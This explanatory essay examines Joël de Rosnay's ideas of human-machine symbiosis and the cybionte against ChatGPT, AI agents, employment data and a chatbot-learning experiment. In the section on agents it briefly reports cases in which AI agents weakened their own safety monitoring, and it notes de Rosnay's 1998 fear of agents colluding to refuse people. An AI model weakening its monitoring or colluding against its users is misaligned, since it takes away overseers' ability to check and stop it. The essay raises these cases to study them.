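# Joël de Rosnay on ChatGPT and generative AI

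## What did Joël de Rosnay mean by human-machine symbiosis before ChatGPT?

Joël de Rosnay (born 1937) is a Mauritius-born French scientist, science writer and futurist. Since the 1990s he has argued that people and digital machines are growing into a symbiosis, a lasting partnership from which both gain abilities. According to *Joël de Rosnay Resume*, the career summary on his website, he worked on biology and computer graphics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then as scientific attaché at the French embassy in the United States, and from 1971 to 1975 for a venture capital group. Logean (2017), in *L'avenir de l'humanité réside dans l'intelligence collective augmentée*, an interview for the Swiss newspaper *Le Temps*, instead says he was at MIT from 1969 to 1975. He directed research applications at the Institut Pasteur in Paris from 1975 to 1985, and was director of forecasting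 at the Cité des Sciences et de l'Industrie, the Paris science museum, until 2002. His book *Le Macroscope* (1975) introduced French readers to systems thinking, the study of how parts interact within a whole. The macroscope is an imaginary instrument for seeing the very complex, as a microscope is for seeing the very small.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is an example of generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or code after training on large collections of examples. It runs on a large language model, which developers train first to predict the next piece of a text and then to answer requests. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. De Rosnay developed his idea of symbiosis well before these systems existed. His texts from 1986 to 2017 concern telecommunications,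 the web, smartphones and the machine learning of their day.

### The cybionte

Biologists use "symbiosis" to describe a close association between organisms of different species, such as the fungus and alga in a lichen. In an interview published in *Une vision du futur* (Casalegno, 1998), de Rosnay extended the word to people's ties with their computers and with ecosystems. He said he used it as a convenient way of speaking, and left open whether any boundary separates the natural from the artificial.

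In a March 2011 magazine interview, de Rosnay described what each partner gains. People hand over the management of information, and part of their memory, to the network. The web works efficiently thanks to the "human neurons" in it. The interviewer objected that symbiotic partners, in the strict sense, cannot survive apart. De Rosnay answered that the symbiosis would be optional and that people would unplug from time to time, partly because the brain needs pauses in order to learn. This makes the idea more attractive but weakens the biological analogy. It is also unclear how working efficiently benefits the web itself, rather than the people who use it.

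The larger partner in this symbiosis is the cybionte ("Cybion" or "Cybiont" in some English texts), a planetary organism whose name de Rosnay formed from "cybernetics" (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things) and "biology". His *Le cerveau planétaire* (1986) describes an early version, in which satellites, optical fibres and computer networks join human brains into a planetary brain. *L'homme symbiotique* (1995) gives the full account and describes people as the cells of companies, cities, economies and ecosystems. The English edition, *The Symbiotic Man* (2000), counts all humans, machines, organisms, networks and nations as parts of the cybionte.

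*Homo symbioticus* (Resch, 1999), a review of de Rosnay's book, describes the organism's anatomy. Markets, factories, power plants, streets and communication networks serve as its organs, nerves and metabolism. It feeds on carbohydrates, fossil fuels and electricity, and the internet is the embryo of its brain. The organism is also ill, with global warming as its fever, because the economy lets people use up natural resources without paying for them.

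People act as both cells and neurons in this body. As cells, they keep it running through ordinary activity, without seeing the whole. In the 1998 interview, de Rosnay compared them to enzymes in a primitive cell the size of the planet, working on a structure that nobody planned. As neurons, they pass messages. In *The convergence of biology and computers*, an undated talk that cites work up to 2000, de Rosnay explained this second role using the neurophysiologist Donald Hebb's theory that repeated stimulation strengthens some connections in the brain, so that groups of cells store information. He proposed that hyperlinks, bookmarks and address books stabilise some paths between people and websites in the same way. He expected a "global consciousness" to arise from these links.

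De Rosnay borrowed a model from the biologist Stuart Kauffman to show how something new could appear suddenly. In the model, someone scatters many buttons on a floor and ties random pairs together with thread. With few threads, most buttons stay loose or form small clusters. Once there are more than half as many threads as buttons, one giant cluster forms abruptly. De Rosnay replaced the buttons with websites and the threads with links, and suggested that past some similar ratio the network would probably become a form of "macrolife", gradually becoming conscious of its own existence.

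The model supports much less than this. A giant cluster means only that threads connect most of the buttons, directly or through other buttons, which has no bearing on consciousness. De Rosnay's figure for the internet of the time, an average of 50 links per site, is also far above the threshold of one half, so under the model the sudden change had already happened.

It is unclear how literally de Rosnay meant the organism. In Casalegno's interview he called the cybionte a hypothetical model and a useful metaphor, but in the same answer said it already exists in a primitive state. He used the metaphor in what he called the "retroprospective" method, which involves imagining a future in which people and the planetary organism live well together, then working backwards to the choices that would lead there. The metaphor can be useful for this even if the organism is not real. The literal claim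 needs evidence, which researchers sympathetic to the idea found lacking. According to Principia Cybernetica's *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism*, Francis Heylighen and Donald T. Campbell concluded in 1995 that humanity could not yet count as a superorganism and that serious obstacles stood in the way.

A cyborg is one body with machine parts in it, whereas de Rosnay's symbiotic human is a person in partnership with a system outside the body. People and this system together form a new collective organism, the cybionte. De Rosnay told Casalegno that the man of the future would be neither a superman nor a "biorobot". His idea still allowed for devices in the body. Since the early 1980s he had promoted direct links between nerve cells and circuits under the name "biotics", and he saw them as one more channel between a person and the network.

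In 1998 de Rosnay also predicted that software "intelligent agents" would become the most common electronic beings in cyberspace and would live in symbiosis with people. He meant expert programs that learn a user's habits, sort mail, arrange meetings with other agents, compare prices and follow investments. He warned that someone could capture an agent that knows its owner's secrets and turn it against the owner, and that agents negotiating with one another might band together to refuse what people ask of them. The programs he had in mind were prototypes without language models, but the division of labour he described is close to that of today's AI agents.

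### The 2015 case for hyperhumanism

On 26 April 2015 the French magazine *L'Obs* published an opinion article by de Rosnay, drawn from lectures on transhumanism that he had given in February at the Grand Orient de France, a Masonic organisation. De Rosnay (2015) was responding to warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking, the Microsoft founder Bill Gates and the entrepreneur Elon Musk that AI could threaten humanity. He attributed the alarm partly to the Frankenstein myth, the fear that a creation will turn on its maker, and partly to the fear of losing work. He also saw something religious in the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "singularity", the predicted moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence.

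De Rosnay said transhumanists want to meet this threat by turning individuals into superhumans. He called their programme elitist because only people with money could pay for the new abilities. He also called it egotistical, because what comes from nature must return to nature, and life and death are inseparable throughout evolution. Finally, he called it narcissistic because the quest for immortality would make the old and the young compete for resources and power, and might produce a caste of superhumans. But he added that transhumanist advances deserve respect, since they could lengthen life and push back the limits of the body.

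De Rosnay called his alternative hyperhumanism. Humanity would develop collectively through symbiosis with machines, and people would become more human in the process. He thought fraternity, empathy and solidarity might grow in ways nobody can yet imagine, because competition and the need to survive now hold back some dimensions of the brain. He offered virtual rather than biological immortality, in which everyone benefits from everyone else's ideas and works and passes them on. By 2017 he was calling the result "augmented collective intelligence".

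The two programmes are less distinct than their labels suggest. In the interview with Logean, de Rosnay welcomed the prospect of processors implanted in the brain, and imagined people learning complex tasks instantly, as if by downloading an application. Most transhumanists would recognise that aim as their own. The remaining difference is who gets the technology and what they use it for. The charge of elitism then depends on prices and public policy, and it applies to an expensive implant whether its maker calls the purpose individual or collective.

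Another difficulty is why people would act for the common good. Resch pointed out that an egoist gains most when others look after the common good and he does not, so a society of egoists will always produce too little of it. In *L'homme symbiotique*, de Rosnay expected networks to strengthen people's feeling of belonging to a wider community, and relied on education and regulation for the rest. Resch argued that regulation would be unnecessary if people could see at once that the "new humanism" was in their interest. Publishers Weekly's *The Symbiotic Man* (2000), a short review of the English edition, also found that de Rosnay overestimated people's willingness to give up private interests, and added that he had not thought deeply about consciousness or artificial intelligence. The 2015 article says more about AI, but it only expresses hope that people will act for the common good, without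 explaining what would lead them to do so.

### Do linked brains also advance exponentially?

Replying to Hawking, Gates and Musk, de Rosnay accused them of comparing machines, which improve exponentially, with brains, which change linearly. The comparison reminded him of Thomas Malthus, who contrasted exponential population growth with linear growth in the food supply. In his view, they should have considered the brain together with its technologies, because a brain in symbiosis with robots, AI and networks evolves along with them, and so also exponentially.

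The evidence for this is slight. De Rosnay appealed to "an in-depth study of technical and societal trends" without naming a study or giving a figure. Elsewhere in the article he wrote that AI was still undeveloped and that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, does not apply to it. That is hard to reconcile with exponential progress in machine intelligence.

Even if the combined system does grow exponentially, the human part may not keep up. As an invented example, suppose people contribute a fixed 100 units of useful thought a year, while machines contribute 1 unit in the first year and double their contribution every year after that.

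| Year | Human | Machine | Total | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 99% |
| 5 | 100 | 32 | 132 | 76% |
| 7 | 100 | 128 | 228 | 44% |
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | 1,124 | 9% |

The total grows elevenfold in ten years and is nearly doubling each year by the end, although people contribute the same amount as before. Exponential growth in the human contribution would not be enough either if it were slower than the machine part's. If the human contribution rose by 20% a year, its share would still be 38% after ten years but below 0.5% after twenty. To hold its share, the human part must grow as fast as the machine part, and Hawking and the others doubted that it could.

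De Rosnay could have made a better defence by arguing that human and machine contributions multiply, rather than add as they do in the illustration. If machine output is worth nothing without human judgement, the total still grows quickly and people remain indispensable however little they change. The word "symbiosis" does not specify how the contributions combine, which depends on the task and can change as machines learn to do the judging.

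People can do a small share of the work and still hold a large share of the power, as long as they can check the machines and stop them. The article's condition therefore matters more than its claim about growth. According to the summary, the brain will gain new dimensions only as long as humans can ensure worldwide control of AI. In the body, de Rosnay asks for something vaguer, a "synergetic relationship" between AI and interconnected brains, which describes a good outcome but not a means of preventing a bad one.

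De Rosnay made human control a condition, which put him closer to his opponents than his tone suggests. By his own account, Musk was giving millions to find ways of controlling AI, or even stopping it. Both men thought the result depends on human control, but they differed over how likely people are to keep it. De Rosnay did not estimate that likelihood or name a body that could exercise control worldwide. He came closest to describing a mechanism in 2017, when he told Logean that governments had few means against the digital monopolies of Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon. He put his hopes in citizens regulating together through social networks, though Facebook runs the largest of these.

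### The cell in the body

De Rosnay knew that many people fear being absorbed into something larger than themselves. He responded with an analogy, writing in 2015 that a red blood cell, a white blood cell or a liver cell is much more "itself" in the body than in a laboratory dish. He spoke of laws of differentiation and integration, by which parts become more distinct as they join a whole.

The idea comes from the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. At the end of the article, de Rosnay contrasted Teilhard's "Omega Point", a final convergence of minds, with the singularity. Lafontaine (2002), in *Teilhard de Chardin, prophète du cyberespace*, quotes Teilhard's formula that union differentiates, whether the parts are cells of a body or members of a society. She reads it as a loss for the individual, who no longer counts as a separate subject and becomes a stage in a larger process.

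The analogy is half right as biology. Cells do specialise in a body, and a liver cell in a dish soon loses many of its functions. But cells that specialise also lose some of their own equipment. McShea (2002), in *A complexity drain on cells in the evolution of multicellularity*, found that the cells of animals and land plants have significantly fewer kinds of internal parts than free-living single-celled organisms. One possible reason is that the body takes over tasks such as feeding and defence, so keeping the parts for them would waste the cell's resources. De Rosnay's first example is an extreme case, since a mature human red blood cell has no nucleus and cannot divide.

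Cells evolved to bear such losses for a reason that does not apply to people. Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024), in *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*, explain that organisms whose cells can reproduce only as part of the group have evolved only where the group grows by cell division. The cells are then clones, so a gene that makes one cell sterile can still spread if it helps the whole. People are not clones, and their interests diverge. Heylighen and Campbell, in a passage on the website Principia Cybernetica (1995), draw the same contrast between people and sterile insect castes. In human organisations, they write, what is best for the organisation continuously conflicts with individual well-being.

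The analogy therefore shows specialisation, but not freedom or well-being. A cell becomes more itself by performing its function better, and nobody thinks it can be unhappy about that. A worker who repeats one operation all day is also highly specialised, but may be neither free nor content.

Heylighen later defended the superorganism against the charge that it would be totalitarian. In Principia Cybernetica's *The superorganism*, written in 2000, he argued that a more differentiated society gives people more occupations and ways of life to choose from. He also invoked Ashby's law of requisite variety, a cybernetic principle that a system needs responses as varied as the disturbances it faces. A planetary organism would therefore do best if its members made their own decisions and followed different strategies. This is a reasonable answer to the picture of a human beehive, but it justifies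 freedom by its usefulness to the whole. It therefore gives no protection to a person whose freedom isn't useful, or to people in general if machines supplied the variety more efficiently.

De Rosnay also saw a danger that people could be controlled from outside and unable to refuse, much as cells in a body are controlled by hormones. In a March 2011 interview, four years before the *L'Obs* article, he said the greatest risk lay in information returning from the outside world to the brain. He thought it quite possible to change how a brain works by sending it information the person is unaware of. For example, a signal could make the body produce certain hormones, so that someone feels pleasure or satisfaction while negotiating a contract or being interrogated. He said secret services dreamed of this and were reportedly working on it.

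De Rosnay said that mixing biological and virtual information could produce a collective memory and a planetary "co-consciousness", the embryo of the planetary organism he called the cybionte. The whole project thus depends on the same connection that would let someone manipulate a person unnoticed, but he did not conclude that people should keep it closed. He also allowed that the cybionte might turn into a Big Brother or a parasite that destroys humanity. When the interviewer asked how people could stay in command, he replied that they did not yet control the speed of technical change and seemed unable to regulate complex systems democratically. He said digital tools might help with that, but for the moment this was only a wish.

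## Are ChatGPT and similar systems an extension of human intelligence?

De Rosnay would probably say that ChatGPT and similar systems extend human intelligence, but there is no known interview, talk or article from after 2022 in which he discusses ChatGPT or any other AI. There is also no known dated source in which he uses "auxiliary intelligence", a phrase for AI as a helper to human thought that would fit his views well. More than five years before ChatGPT, he described augmented intelligence, meaning individual or collective human intelligence extended by machines. His account was concrete enough to compare with current systems.

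### The augmented person of 2017

When Logean asked in April 2017 how AI could make people "more human", de Rosnay described two stages. In the first, AI would complement people, as he thought it already did for 18- to 25-year-olds. For them, he said, the smartphone was a prosthesis, an addition that augments the body, rather than a communication tool. By downloading applications, one person could do ten jobs in a start-up, including accounting, promotion and marketing. In the second stage, over the following decades, people would live in symbiosis with AI, which would lead to augmented collective intelligence.

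It is hard to tell where the first stage ends. When Logean suggested that symbiosis sounded like science fiction, de Rosnay again pointed to the smartphone, which he said already gave people a symbiotic relationship with a "clickable" environment, for instance through QR codes. He said later interfaces would sit on the skin, in the head or in clothing, and link the body directly to the machine. The two stages thus seem to differ mainly in how close the device is to the body. ChatGPT fits this scale badly because it can take over far more of a person's thinking than a 2017 application could, yet people still use it by typing on a phone.

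His medical example shows the division of work between person and machine more clearly. Logean mentioned Watson, an IBM program that she said could make a diagnosis in seconds, and asked whether doctors should fear for their profession. De Rosnay said they should not, and that doctors who knew how to use an AI's suggestions and its help in searching the scientific literature would become "augmented doctors". Software would give them a full view of a patient's file a few minutes before the consultation, leaving them time for human contact. Because the doctor still makes the decisions, with software supplying information and suggestions, this is a form of auxiliary intelligence, though he did not call it that.

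De Rosnay also urged people to live in symbiosis with robots, "this new species" that humans have created, rather than against them. This differs from his idea of a prosthesis, which becomes part of a person and has no interests of its own, whereas a species lives alongside people and may compete with them. The phrase "extension of human intelligence" fits only the prosthesis. Symbiosis, in its biological sense, requires two organisms, so the term applies to the species but not to a prosthesis. De Rosnay used both ideas without choosing between them. This mattered little while his main example was a phone, which few people would mistake for a partner, but it matters more with ChatGPT, which holds conversations, and with AI agents, which take actions.

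*What will humanity be like tomorrow?*, a lecture announcement from the Brussels arts centre Flagey, quotes de Rosnay on a "communal added intelligence", apparently a loose translation of the same phrase. In it he says that AI will not make people the slaves of machines, and he blames individualism, competition, selfishness and centralisation for holding back the brain, almost the same list he gave Logean. The resemblance suggests that the lecture took place around the same time, but the announcement is undated, so it cannot be used as evidence of what he thinks about language models.

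### What changed with ChatGPT

Some current claims about generative AI repeat de Rosnay's 2017 idea under new names. Companies sell language models as "assistants" and "copilots", and a doctor who asks a chatbot to summarise the literature fits his description of the augmented doctor, but with a better program.

The range of tasks the software can handle has changed more. The start-up owner of 2017 picked a separate application for each job. A bookkeeping application added up the figures, but the owner still had to work out what they meant and write to the bank. ChatGPT can explain the figures, suggest how much to borrow and draft the letter. It therefore supplies some of the judgement that the owner used to supply between applications.

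The collective part of the idea has changed too. De Rosnay expected collective intelligence to come from people exchanging ideas through social networks, blogs and sharing platforms. A language model also draws on the writing of many people, so one could call it stored collective intelligence. But those people did not set out to cooperate, and the user deals with a company's program rather than with them. De Rosnay hoped that AI would give people more time for others, generosity and solidarity. Someone who asks ChatGPT instead of an online forum may well save time, but has no contact with other people when doing so.

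The prosthesis comparison also leaves out ownership. An artificial leg belongs to its wearer, but OpenAI runs ChatGPT on computers it controls, receives what users type, and can change how the system behaves from one day to the next. De Rosnay raised a related concern when he told Logean that the big technology companies were building their monopolies on people's health data, and that this clearly violated their most intimate private life. But he did not ask whether something a company controls can be part of a person.

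### Does an extension need a mind?

The philosopher Anne Alombert, of the Université Paris-VIII, gives a reason to reject the idea of a new species, although she was not writing about de Rosnay. In a 2025 essay in La Vie des idées, she argues that the term "artificial intelligence" implicitly attributes mental capacities to technical devices. She would rather ask how the industries that make these devices affect people's minds. She calls it a mythology to believe that growing computing power is about to produce a machine that surpasses human abilities, and says the open letter of March 2023, in which Musk and other signatories warned of "digital minds", belongs to the same mythology. She adds that the philosopher Gilbert Simondon was criticising this way of imagining technology as early as the 1960s.

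This objection barely weakens the idea of augmented intelligence. A telescope extends sight without seeing, and a language model might likewise extend thought without understanding. If the software has no mind, the only intelligence at work is human, which is what "extension" implies. The objection does count against describing AI as a robot species or a symbiotic partner. The telescope comparison is limited, however, because an astronomer still has to look, whereas someone using ChatGPT can get a finished argument without doing any of the reasoning.

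Another of Alombert's arguments is harder for de Rosnay to reconcile with his view. In La Grande Conversation's *Aux miroirs de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), a discussion with Henri Verdier, she said that people who speak of artificial intelligence assume that human and machine intelligence are separate. She pointed to writing as an earlier technology that people used to put knowledge outside themselves. Verdier mentioned biologists' finding that reading connects the brain's visual and auditory areas, so learning to read physically changes the reader.

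On this view, tools have always helped to form human intelligence, so it was never complete before machines augmented it. De Rosnay came close to saying this in 2015, when he insisted on considering the brain together with its technologies. But the word "augmented" suggests that machines only add abilities. If a tool changes the mind that uses it, the mind may also lose some.

Alombert thinks that ChatGPT causes such a loss. In Le Monde (2025) she said it supplies ready-made thinking and creates an uncritical relationship to information, in which the user decides nothing. This is too strong as a general claim, since a doctor who asks for three possible diagnoses and rules out two has made a significant decision. It is more plausible as a warning about habit, because a person who can reject an answer may stop reading answers closely. The 2026 discussion also raises the danger that people will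 become unable to do without the technology.

Dependence on these systems does not by itself show whether they extend human intelligence, since literate societies also depend on writing. Dependence becomes serious when using the tool erodes the knowledge a person needs to judge its output. The augmented doctor, for example, is safe only while she can still recognise a bad diagnosis.

### From one answer to hours of work

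In a chapter on where today's AI is leading, the philosopher Daniel Andler and the cognitive scientist Mehdi Khamassi (2025) explained that researchers had long given up on artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, and returned to it because of progress in generative AI. They thought that such a machine did not yet exist and perhaps never would, but that new forms of artificial intelligence were emerging. They also found both intelligence and autonomy difficult to characterise.

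One can judge whether a system extends human intelligence, without defining "extension" or "intelligence", by asking whether a person sets the goal, can check the result and can stop the system. De Rosnay did not pose these questions, but they make the human control he called for somewhat more concrete.

A tenant who asks a chatbot to write a complaint about a broken boiler sets the goal, can read the letter before sending it, and can end the exchange by closing the window. Checking the letter is the weak point, because the chatbot may cite a nonexistent housing rule, which she will notice only if she looks it up. Even so, the letter has no effect on her or her landlord until she acts on it.

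Now suppose she gives an agent access to her email and bank account, tells it to settle the dispute, and goes to work. She has set the overall goal, but the agent sets the smaller ones and decides, for example, whether to threaten legal action or hold back the rent. By evening it may have taken 200 actions. Checking them all at a minute each would take more than three hours. If only one is harmful and she checks 20 at random, she has a one in ten chance of finding it. She can stop the agent whenever she notices that something is wrong, but she cannot take back an email that the landlord has read.

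The same language model could run both the chatbot and the agent, so whether it extends the tenant's intelligence depends less on the model than on the powers she gives it and how long she lets it work unsupervised. An agent designed to ask for permission before it spends money or writes to anyone would leave the most important choices to her. Some results are also much easier to check than to produce, such as a timetable in which no two meetings may overlap.

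These safeguards work only if the agent respects them. In October 2026 OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Two cases cannot show how often this happens, but they show that an agent can interfere with the monitoring people use to check it and decide when to stop it, even when nobody has given it a hostile goal.

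Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct for its own models addresses this problem. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The tenant's agent would have to leave the dispute unsettled if settling it required exceeding its permissions. This is far more specific than the worldwide control that de Rosnay made a condition in 2015. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it is evidence of what the company wants from its models, not of how they behave.

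Some in the industry aim instead for a machine that thinks on its own. At the World Policy Conference (2024), Andler said that AI helps people with all sorts of tasks, but that a fully autonomous thinking machine is neither realistic nor desirable. He added that most people in the industry who talk about generative AI clearly have such a machine in mind. If he is right, many developers see the helpful assistant as a step toward it. Agents can now work alone for much longer than in 2024, which makes the claim that such a machine is unrealistic harder to defend, but does not show whether it would be desirable.

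De Rosnay's side could reply that an extension of human intelligence can make some choices itself. The head of a laboratory extends her own abilities through assistants who plan their own days, and she remains in charge because she chooses the aims, reviews the work and can end a project. An agent that picks its own steps could extend its user's intelligence in the same way. Greater autonomy also depends on human decisions. Andler (2024) said when he opened the same session that AI, as far as anyone knows, does not steer itself, so people have a say in where it goes. Developers decide which powers to give an agent, and governments can forbid some of them.

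This is a good reply, but an assistant who misleads the head of the laboratory may lose a job and a reputation, and usually knows without asking what she would object to. An agent has no career to protect and may guess her wishes badly. The reply also makes de Rosnay's claim conditional, since an agent would extend human intelligence only in tasks where someone really keeps control. The developer may have that control instead of the user. If OpenAI can redirect an agent and the tenant cannot, the agent would extend the company's reach more than hers.

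## What does de Rosnay expect AI to do to work and education?

De Rosnay expects robots and AI to destroy jobs in some fields and create them in others, and he thinks people should put education before fear of the machines. He set out these views in 2015 and 2017, before ChatGPT appeared, so readers can compare them with what has happened since.

In the *L'Obs* article of April 2015, de Rosnay listed three fears about AI: that a creation will turn on its maker, that people will lose their jobs, and that work itself will end. He imagined robots gradually taking the least skilled jobs while AI came to rival doctors, lawyers, journalists and teachers, and he asked what would then remain for human beings. He treated the end of work as a separate fear because work creates social ties and gives many people's lives meaning, which a replacement income would not do.

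He left the question open. He observed that people in Japan see robots as essential assistants, then argued that we should fear artificial intelligence less than "natural stupidity". He concluded that human education and training matter most, and that people must "educate" the robots at the same time. He did not say what schools should teach. Education protects people from unemployment only if employers still need what they have learned, and most of the professions on his list already require years of study.

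### Jobs destroyed and jobs created

De Rosnay discussed the subject again in a joint interview with Hervé Adam, general manager of the engineering company VINCI Energies France. The online version is undated, but the company's magazine The Agility Effect (2017) printed the interview in its Winter 2017 issue, and one question refers to that spring's French presidential campaign as past.

The magazine's editors wrote that both men thought automation need not destroy jobs, provided that people defend a "collective and connected vision of humanity". De Rosnay himself was more cautious. He said robotics would destroy jobs in some areas but create them in others, "if only" in making robots, maintaining them and working on their interfaces. Adam said he was not worried, though his company sells automation, so he had an interest in being reassuring. He expected new occupations, such as data scientists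 and managers of digital building models, and thought higher productivity would bring industrial jobs back to rich countries.

Making and maintaining robots cannot replace all the jobs lost to robots. Suppose a factory owner employs ten people at €30,000 a year each, or €300,000 in total. The owner will buy robots only if they cost less, say €200,000 a year. Even if all of that money went to technicians and engineers earning €40,000 each, it would support only five jobs. The €100,000 saved may create more jobs through lower prices or new investment, but those could be in another town and require different skills. De Rosnay's "if only" suggests that he saw robot maintenance as the minimum. Maintenance would replace an even smaller share of the jobs lost to a language model, because one team can maintain a system that millions of people use.

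Adam's other arguments have similar limits. A factory job that returns to France from abroad helps France but doesn't increase the number of jobs worldwide. He also compared AI to the mechanisation of farming, in which machines took over tedious tasks while people kept developing their skills. But roughly four in ten French workers farmed around 1900, compared with fewer than one in thirty today. Most of the others, or more often their children, moved into different work over several generations rather than becoming better-equipped farmers. The comparison gives some reason to be confident about the total number of jobs, but much less reason to expect that people will keep the particular jobs they have.

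Two other articles in the same issue of The Agility Effect show that technology can help workers without protecting their jobs. Rudolf Bauer, of the VINCI Energies brand Axians, described a chatbot for repair technicians. A technician who reaches a damaged transformer can ask what has happened to it in recent weeks, whether the spare part is in stock and whether there is any danger, but somebody still has to make the repair. Philippe Conus, who directs VINCI Facilities, made a similar case for robots that guide visitors around offices so that receptionists can concentrate on service. He added that the robots could also count people, take inventories and detect lighting faults when they had no visitors to guide. Because such a robot does part of several people's jobs, an employer may then need fewer people for the rest.

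The effect on employment depends on how much more customers want to buy. If software doubles what each technician can repair, the company needs half as many technicians for the same number of repairs, and all of them keep their jobs only if demand doubles too. The same applies when a start-up owner uses applications to do ten jobs alone, as in the example de Rosnay gave Logean. She gains a great deal, and her business might never have existed without the applications, but she has less reason to hire an accountant.

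### Taxing robots

De Rosnay took the replacement of workers seriously enough to consider a robot tax, which Benoît Hamon, the Socialist candidate, had proposed during the 2017 campaign. He told The Agility Effect that the idea was worth pursuing. Workers pay contributions that secure their social rights. When a robot replaces them, the contributions stop, so in theory the state could tax the robot to make up the loss. This argument depends on robots replacing workers, which is hard to reconcile with the editors' "no".

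He also mentioned a European proposal to make robots "electronic persons" with rights and obligations, and thought this could lead to taxation. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider this status, mainly to settle who pays for damage that autonomous robots cause. In the same vote it rejected a robot tax. Adam objected that a tax in France alone would drive investment to other countries, and said automation was a key factor in Germany's industrial success.

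Generative AI makes the tax harder to design. An industrial robot stands in one factory, where an inspector can estimate how many people it replaced. But a law firm that stops recruiting trainees because its lawyers use ChatGPT hasn't bought a robot or dismissed anyone. The state could instead tax spending on AI, or the profits of the companies that supply it. Taxing profits runs into a problem de Rosnay raised in the same interview, where he called the big technology companies "business-States" that fail to pay tax in the countries where they produce.

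He also complained that these companies turn people into "pronetarians", a play on "proletarians", whose work creates value for the platforms. He was speaking years before ChatGPT, but the idea fits generative AI well, because language models trained on people's writing can now compete with some of those writers for paid work. De Rosnay again hoped that citizens would organise online, this time through a "cyberboycott", which he called undoubtedly effective. A boycott would do little for an employee whose manager requires the software, or for a writer whose work is already in the training data.

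### Employment since ChatGPT

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, compared young American workers by their occupations' exposure to AI, meaning roughly how much of the work AI can do. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. This figure is a gap between groups, which can open without any dismissals if employment grows in one group and stays flat in the other, so it does not mean that AI eliminated 19% of those jobs.

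The result counts against de Rosnay, who had described almost the same age group to Logean as the first to benefit from AI. Beginners do much of the drafting, summarising and routine programming that a language model does well. Young people may well be the most at ease with the technology, but that does not help them if no company hires them to use it.

The Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, reported a similar pattern. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, yet total headcount has not discernibly fallen. Both can be true because a large drop in hiring can have little effect on headcount. If a company with 1,000 employees normally replaces the 50 who leave each year but hires only 40, it has a fifth fewer openings, while its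 headcount falls by only 1%, which is easy to miss in the statistics.

AI may not be the only cause. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and companies that expect weaker demand often cut hiring before they lay anyone off. Comparing occupations exposed to AI with others removes the effects they all share, but not those that hit some exposed industries harder, as higher interest rates may have done to software companies that depend on investors.

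These studies support de Rosnay's statement that jobs will disappear in some areas, and the lack of widespread displacement so far counts against the end of work. They do not show that AI has created enough new jobs to make up for the lost openings. His forecast is hard to disprove because he gave no numbers or dates. He told The Agility Effect that futurists find it easier to grasp converging trends over 50 years than to see three years ahead. A few years of employment data cannot refute a forecast on that scale, but young people looking for a first job need to know sooner.

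Employment figures describe what companies have done, which may lag behind what AI can do. *Remote Labor Index*, by Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025), measures ability more directly. They gave AI agents real freelance projects, in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis, with the same instructions and files that human professionals had received. Evaluators judged whether a client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's. The best agent succeeded in 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

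This is strong evidence against the idea that AI can only assist. In about two projects out of five, a client could have had the finished work without the freelancer. The other three still fail, and somebody has to find out which ones. For now, that checking gives experienced people work, especially where a mistake is expensive. The index covers only work that a freelancer can deliver as files, so it has no bearing on nurses or electricians.

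De Rosnay expects people to keep an advantage over machines in emotions, complex values and symbols. In the 2017 Agility Effect interview, he said machines cannot fully grasp these parts of human intelligence, which is why he had become critical of calling objects "smart". In 2015, however, he had found it easy to imagine robots that would one day be sensitive, empathetic and even intuitive. If he was right then, the human advantage is temporary. Even a lasting advantage protects only jobs in which an employer or customer will pay for it, and someone who wants a logo may not care whether its designer has feelings.

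### Learning with a chatbot

De Rosnay put education first but did not claim that pupils learn better with AI. He came closest to that claim in 2017, when he described skills being downloaded like applications. A chatbot does almost the opposite, because it gives people the result of a skill they may not have. Finding out whether they also acquire the skill requires experiments.

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran such an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised on problems and then took an exam without any help. During practice, one group had only their books and notes. Another could use a chatbot much like ChatGPT, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third used a tutoring version of the same model, which was instructed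 to give hints instead of answers and given teachers' notes on each problem's solution and the usual mistakes.

| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Exam score without help, compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring chatbot | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Students who used the ordinary chatbot scored higher in practice but learned less. Many asked it for the answer. The students did not think that using it had hurt their exam results. The tutoring version avoided this loss, but its users learned no more than students with a textbook, even though they more than doubled their practice scores.

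The experiment covered one school, one subject and a few short sessions, so it cannot show what years of use would do. GPT-4 also got only about half of the problems right. Current models would make far fewer mistakes, which would probably raise the practice scores further. It is less clear that fewer mistakes would improve learning, because a student who copies a correct answer still skips the reasoning.

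The result fits de Rosnay's general view of innovation. He told The Agility Effect that even a very innovative product does not change society by itself, and that change comes when a community makes the innovation its own as part of a larger system. Both chatbots in Turkey used the same model, but the students' results depended on the instructions it was given and the teachers' work behind them. A school that only buys access to a chatbot has therefore done little to determine how well its students will do.

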